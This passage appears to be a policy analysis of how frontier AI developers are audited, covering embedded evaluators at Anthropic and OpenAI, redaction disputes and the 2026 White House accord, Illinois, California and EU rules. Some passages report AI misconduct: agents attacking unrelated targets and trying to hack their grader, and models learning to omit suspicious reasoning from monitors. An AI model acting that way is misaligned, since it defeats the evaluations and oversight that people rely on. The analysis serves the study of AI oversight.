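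Auditors at another developer could look for the same problem by first listing every route by which people can reach the company's models, such as the public app, employees' tools and contractors' platforms. They should build the list from server and billing records rather than from the safety team's own list, which may omit a route the team forgot to filter.

The auditors find 40 routes, one of which has no filter. If they test ten at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the unfiltered one. A program that searches the logs of all 40 routes for requests that bypassed the filter is much more likely to find that route, if the logs are complete.

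The search turns up an unfiltered platform for contractors. The auditors ask who switched off the filter, whether that person had the authority, and why the risk team did not notice. They also check whether the model gave any contractor dangerous help. Managers can correct factual errors in the draft report, but they cannot change its conclusions.

In the final report, the auditors tell the board how serious the fault was, what caused it, who will fix it and by when. After the deadline, they run the search again. They also check whether new platforms now get a filter automatically, because the company may have repaired one platform without fixing the cause.

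### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a frontier developer has an internal audit team. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking companies' safety governance as a whole. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not involve internal auditors, but a company may have auditors that its framework does not mention.

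Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and executives accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release, but OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations. Internal auditors would give the committee a source of information other than the executives it oversees.

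Under Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must decide and document who assesses their management of systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company choose whether employees or outsiders make the assessment, so signing it does not show that a company has an internal audit team.

Six companies promised the White House internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of December 2026, and these teams could fill the gap. But a team that reports to the head of research would belong to the second line of defence, and somebody else would still have to audit it.

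### Outsiders with a desk at the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

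Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that even a long report can be incomplete. An evaluator with access to the underlying records could notice what the company had omitted.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could send it away. Partly for this reason, Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain the company. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research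 centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's evidence several times despite these ties, but it cannot make Anthropic act on its criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a company from ending the arrangement whenever it liked.

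### What Anthropic and OpenAI arranged

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

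OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The published terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks | Whether models covertly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
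| Access | Similar to the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions within preset categories | Redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

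NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. METR's work may be the most in-depth, since it can set its own priorities while examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

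Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but its terms bar it from publishing what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo must find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. The rule keeps mistakes and gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence Chiodo values most. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

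Short assignments like OpenAI's give evaluators less time to form the friendships with staff that Chiodo worries about, but also less time to learn how the company works. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address conflicts of interest from jobs and money more easily than those from friendship.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Internal auditors could help by tracking each finding, checking the fix and telling the board about any findings that managers had ignored. The embedded team could then spend its time looking for new problems.

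### Who decides what to redact

Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The law professor Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

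The terms give their worry some basis, because Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the permitted categories. "Proprietary" can also cover much of what an evaluator most needs to explain, as in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This lets readers adjust their confidence in the findings even if they cannot check the evidence. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

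A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, again because doing so could speed up other developers. Although Parliament is not a competitor, a leak from a committee could still help Anthropic's rivals.

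OpenAI has agreed that a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. This prevents managers from hiding the findings from the board, but it doesn't give outside readers access to them. A government institute that already handles developers' secrets could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. More disclosure would also help other evaluators. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

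### Access without leaks

Evaluators need to protect secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in terms of sets. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other party. With D for the developer and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

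P(D) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(D)

An evaluator may need to examine the internals of a model that the developer wants to protect from theft. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator's queries to make sure nobody is copying the model. But if the developer sees the test questions, they could end up in training data and spoil the test.

Working in the company's offices solves this problem only for the developer. METR's staff at Anthropic use company equipment, and Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Unless the terms prevent it, the company could learn what the evaluators are looking for before they have finished.

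If companies send the evidence to the evaluator instead, attackers could steal it from the evaluator's systems. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

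Bucknall and colleagues explore using cryptography and special hardware to protect both developers and evaluators. In one design, the developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed part of a computer chip, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip runs the test and releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's material. However, both must trust the chip, and a score alone may not show why the model failed.

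A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a model's weights, is a simpler tool for checking whether a company released the model that evaluators tested. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The evaluator records the hash during the test and compares it with the released model's hash. Somebody still has to confirm that the company calculated the second hash from the model its customers use.

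These tools suit narrow questions with a definite answer. They are little help to an evaluator who wants to ask an engineer about an odd log entry, so they could replace some of what embedded evaluators do, but not most of it.

### What companies' own reviews caught

Anthropic's August report shows that internal review can uncover embarrassing faults and that a company will sometimes publish them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several faults besides the contractors' chats. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and in another, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

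Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to omit suspicious thoughts, and monitors that read the reasoning will then catch less. An outsider who tested only the finished model would see reassuring text and might not know how training had shaped it. An embedded evaluator with access to the training records could find that the reasoning had been graded.

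Internal review can be slow, though. Any checks Anthropic had on its biological filters missed a gap that eventually covered 133 million chats. Outsiders might have missed it too. Anthropic had about 1,300 employees in 2025, so a team of six, like the METR evaluators who arrived the following year, can examine only a small part of the company's work.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. An AI can read far more than six people can, which makes it useful for finding contradictions. But the report was partly about whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, so a favourable review from one of them is weak evidence.

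Earlier outside access could have mattered in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to Apollo Research, testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator who read the logs once a week would probably have been too late to stop the attack. An evaluator or internal auditor who checked the test environment beforehand could have asked whether the agents could reach the internet, who would get an alert if they did, and whether that person could shut them down. Neither would have needed to predict what the agents would do.

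## The audit rules of 2026

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. In September, California passed two laws about auditors, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for both internal and external audits. The accord is the closest any government has come to asking for a dual auditing ecosystem, but unlike the Illinois law, it is voluntary.

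### The White House accord

Trump and the six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two-page text covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and asks them for four layers of checks:

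1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether its aims match its developer's, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
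4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is nearly the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. Two of the four layers include fixing faults, which most audit schemes emphasize less.

All the reports go to the board and none to the public. The company chooses its external auditor, and the accord lets the two of them decide what the auditor may see. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. An evaluator who spends two weeks prompting a model can find out whether a filter blocks dangerous questions, but not whether anyone responded when the filter raised an alarm.

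Nobody can penalise a company that ignores the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might still face a complaint. But Trump did not include the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

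The accord may be a first step. According to its text, the measures might eventually become law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

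### Deadlines for the new auditors

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC, the regulator that appoints the PCAOB's board. Stan lists what the companies agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
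| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards. But an auditor who helps write a standard has a reason to defend it later, and a company could choose an auditor who will accept whatever standards it sets.

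The board committees will have little to read at their first meeting. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks, and the two deadlines are less than five weeks apart. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that December 31 is only the deadline for hiring an auditor, and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies and the task force also have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor.

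The internal team's job has also become less clear. In the September text, the team checks whether the controls work, which is internal auditing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the companies until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is work for the first or second line. A company could rename its existing safety team, meet the December deadline, and still have nobody checking that team's work.

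### Who the companies have chosen

When Anthropic announced METR's arrival in October, it cited the accord's pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, who could presumably fulfil the same pledge. The December deadline therefore probably matters more for the other four signatories.

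Anthropic's evaluators have very different financial ties to the company. METR gets no fee, and it refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require some redactions.

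Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

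A unit of Accenture like Faculty could depend on Anthropic far more than the whole firm does. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron's $52 million was likewise only about 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000, but the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in its customers trusting the technology.

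Investors may give companies a reason to take these checks seriously even without a law. Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and IT之家 reports that the company's investor presentation covered safety at length. But two signatories can comply with the accord using very different checks, which investors may struggle to tell apart.

### Illinois: a yearly audit by law

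Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to "large frontier developers". The revenue threshold is $500 million, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, so the law exempts start-ups and most companies that only use AI.

Most of the act resembles earlier laws in California and New York. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover areas including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model.

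Illinois's AI safety law introduces a requirement that developers retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

How much a compliance audit can achieve depends on which duty the auditor is checking. Some duties are precise. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's system, the auditor could compare when staff first noticed the break-in with when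 they reported it, and two competent auditors with the same logs should reach the same answer.

The framework is harder to audit because the developer writes it, often in the vague language that Stelling and colleagues criticised. Audits in Illinois could therefore repeat the problem with the first DSA audits, in which EY checked whether Facebook followed its own definitions.

The yearly audit could still push companies towards clearer promises, as supporters of repeated audits expect. An auditor who can't tell whether a company kept a promise can say so, and the company has to revise its framework every year anyway. But a company that chooses its own auditor can look for one who accepts vague wording.

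Unlike the accord, the act carries penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes a separate penalty level for repeat violations. An audit that found a breach could become evidence against the company, which gives the company a reason to fix problems before the auditors arrive, but also to dispute their adverse findings.

The act's provisions on disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers take effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At one major release roughly every 110 days, a typical developer will have released about five models between the signing of the act and the start of the audit duty. Auditors need time to hire people and work out methods, but the models that prompted the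 law will be long out of date before their developers are audited under it.

### California: who counts as an auditor

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. Both are mainly about auditors.

California's SB 813 directs the state to set up a way to qualify and designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models and systems. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the organisation Fathom sponsored it. Both call it the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

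A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill passed, describes a version with two kinds of covered audit. One checks whether an AI system complies with state law, and the other assesses a system under an "advanced safety standard". A system could pass the first and fail the second, because the law may not require everything that would make it safe. That version of the bill also provided for a state commission on AI standards and safety, which would have been responsible for keeping the standards up to date.

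AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029. An early version of the bill, from 2025, also let people report misconduct by registered auditors. A registry makes it easier to find out who the auditors are and to notice when the same one is responsible for repeated bad audits. But registration is weaker evidence of skill than designation under SB 813, which requires an organisation to demonstrate its expertise.

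Illinois and California have each passed about half of an audit system. Illinois requires audits but lets developers pick the auditor. California's SB 813 directs the state to qualify auditors, but does not require developers to hire them. The Illinois audit duty will have been in force for a year by the time California's registry is due. A developer in Illinois could choose an auditor with a Californian designation, which would give its customers some evidence of the auditor's competence.

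California's designation would be limited evidence of an audit organisation's honesty. Gujarat's pollution auditors also had state certificates, and many still made up readings. The designation would do more good if California re-examined some of each organisation's audits and withdrew the designation from any organisation that had missed obvious problems.

Virginia also took up independent verification of AI in 2026, in a measure called HB 797.

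### The EU code and the bills in Congress

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree both to test their models that pose "systemic risk" and to have qualified independent evaluators test them.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. One way to search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but a company could abuse it by setting terms that good evaluators might refuse, such as a ban on publication or a very short deadline.

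The company chooses the evaluators, but the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American rule yet in force gives a public body comparable powers over frontier models.

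Several proposals in Congress would go further than the accord. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would leave to the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed an earlier version, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except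 that the company could not choose or remove them.

None of these is law, and Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### What each instrument supplies

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Mainly AI auditors | Developers of models with systemic risk |
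| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The state decides which organisations qualify | The company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Main criteria | Companies' internal standards | The act, including the company's own framework | State law or an advanced safety standard | The code, including the company's own framework |
| Penalty | None | Fines | Loss of designation would be the natural one | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
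| Key date | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 | Enforcement since August 2026 |

The accord is the only one of these built around two separate audits that report to the same committee, so it has the best chance of catching faults that one team misses. It also gives companies a regular place to compare methods. Its weakness is that everything depends on what the company and its board want to do. A committee of directors could insist on repairs or accept a summary and do nothing more, and outsiders would not know which.

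Illinois requires repeated audits and gives developers a legal reason to prepare for them. It also makes developers report incidents to the state, so officials could check whether last year's audit had covered whatever went wrong. California adds a check on auditors' competence. The EU has the strongest penalty and the only public body that can already send in its own experts. However, its code calls for evaluations of models, which can miss problems in how a company is run.

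Nobody has copied the Gujarat reform's payment rules. Whenever a developer needs an outside auditor, the developer chooses one, and no common fund pays the fee. There are no random re-checks either. Anthropic has acknowledged that it should not pay its own evaluator, but it can't set up a common fund alone.

### Who should write the standards

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Faisal reports that they will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body. The people who know most about frontier models will therefore write the first standards, which will also apply to their own companies.

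Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker if joining the AI body is voluntary. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. Without similar requirements and oversight, an AI body would be more like Responsible Care, whose members could expect no punishment for breaking its codes. INPO did better, but it had the backing of a regulator and an insurer.

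The permanent standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose would still need the companies' help, because outsiders often don't know what can go wrong in training a model. But the board would make the final decision. If engineers at four companies say a proposed test is impractical, an independent board can ask for evidence and adopt the test anyway, while a meeting of the four companies will probably drop it.

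Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style body to inspect AI auditors. If each of the six signatories has one external audit a year, inspectors could re-examine all six audits, whereas the PCAOB re-examines only a sample. But in such a small industry, the inspectors would probably have worked with the people they were inspecting. The body could also lose its political support, as the PCAOB's recent troubles show.

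Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical model tests. This would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their auditors, but it would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as nuclear regulators do, and those people could earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

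The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, cares less about who does an audit than about whether its scope fits its purpose and whether the auditor is independent enough for how heavily others will rely on the result. On the first point, Illinois has a fairly clear purpose for its audits, which is to check compliance. The accord's audits are meant to assess whether controls "work", which could mean almost anything until someone decides what the controls are for.

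Desai makes the same complaint about the accord's auditors. The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain what they left out and submit to independent quality reviews. The article also cites a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a body that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with technical tests repeated every quarter.

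Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business. They might also shut out small research groups like METR, which have done much of the most revealing work on frontier models without such accreditation. But the gap Desai describes is real. One way to fill it would be to require conflict disclosures and quality reviews from all auditors, but accreditation only for audits of governance and security, where accepted methods already exist.

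Desai also worries that smaller developers may not be able to afford a demanding audit. Illinois addresses this with its revenue threshold, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

Software companies, by contrast, object that each state may write its own rules. A developer might then need separate audits of the same controls for Illinois, the next state and the EU. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to be a national standard in practice, since the big developers operate in California, New York and Illinois. Both could be right for now, because the three laws share most of their disclosure rules, but only Illinois has added an audit.

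Airlines had a similar problem when each audited its partners separately, and they solved it by agreeing to accept one shared audit. States could do the same if they agreed on the evidence they need. For example, an auditor would test a developer's incident reporting once, and each state would compare the results with its own deadline. However, anything a single auditor tended to miss would then affect every state that relied on the report. States could spend part of what the shared audit saves on a second team to repeat a few of the tests.
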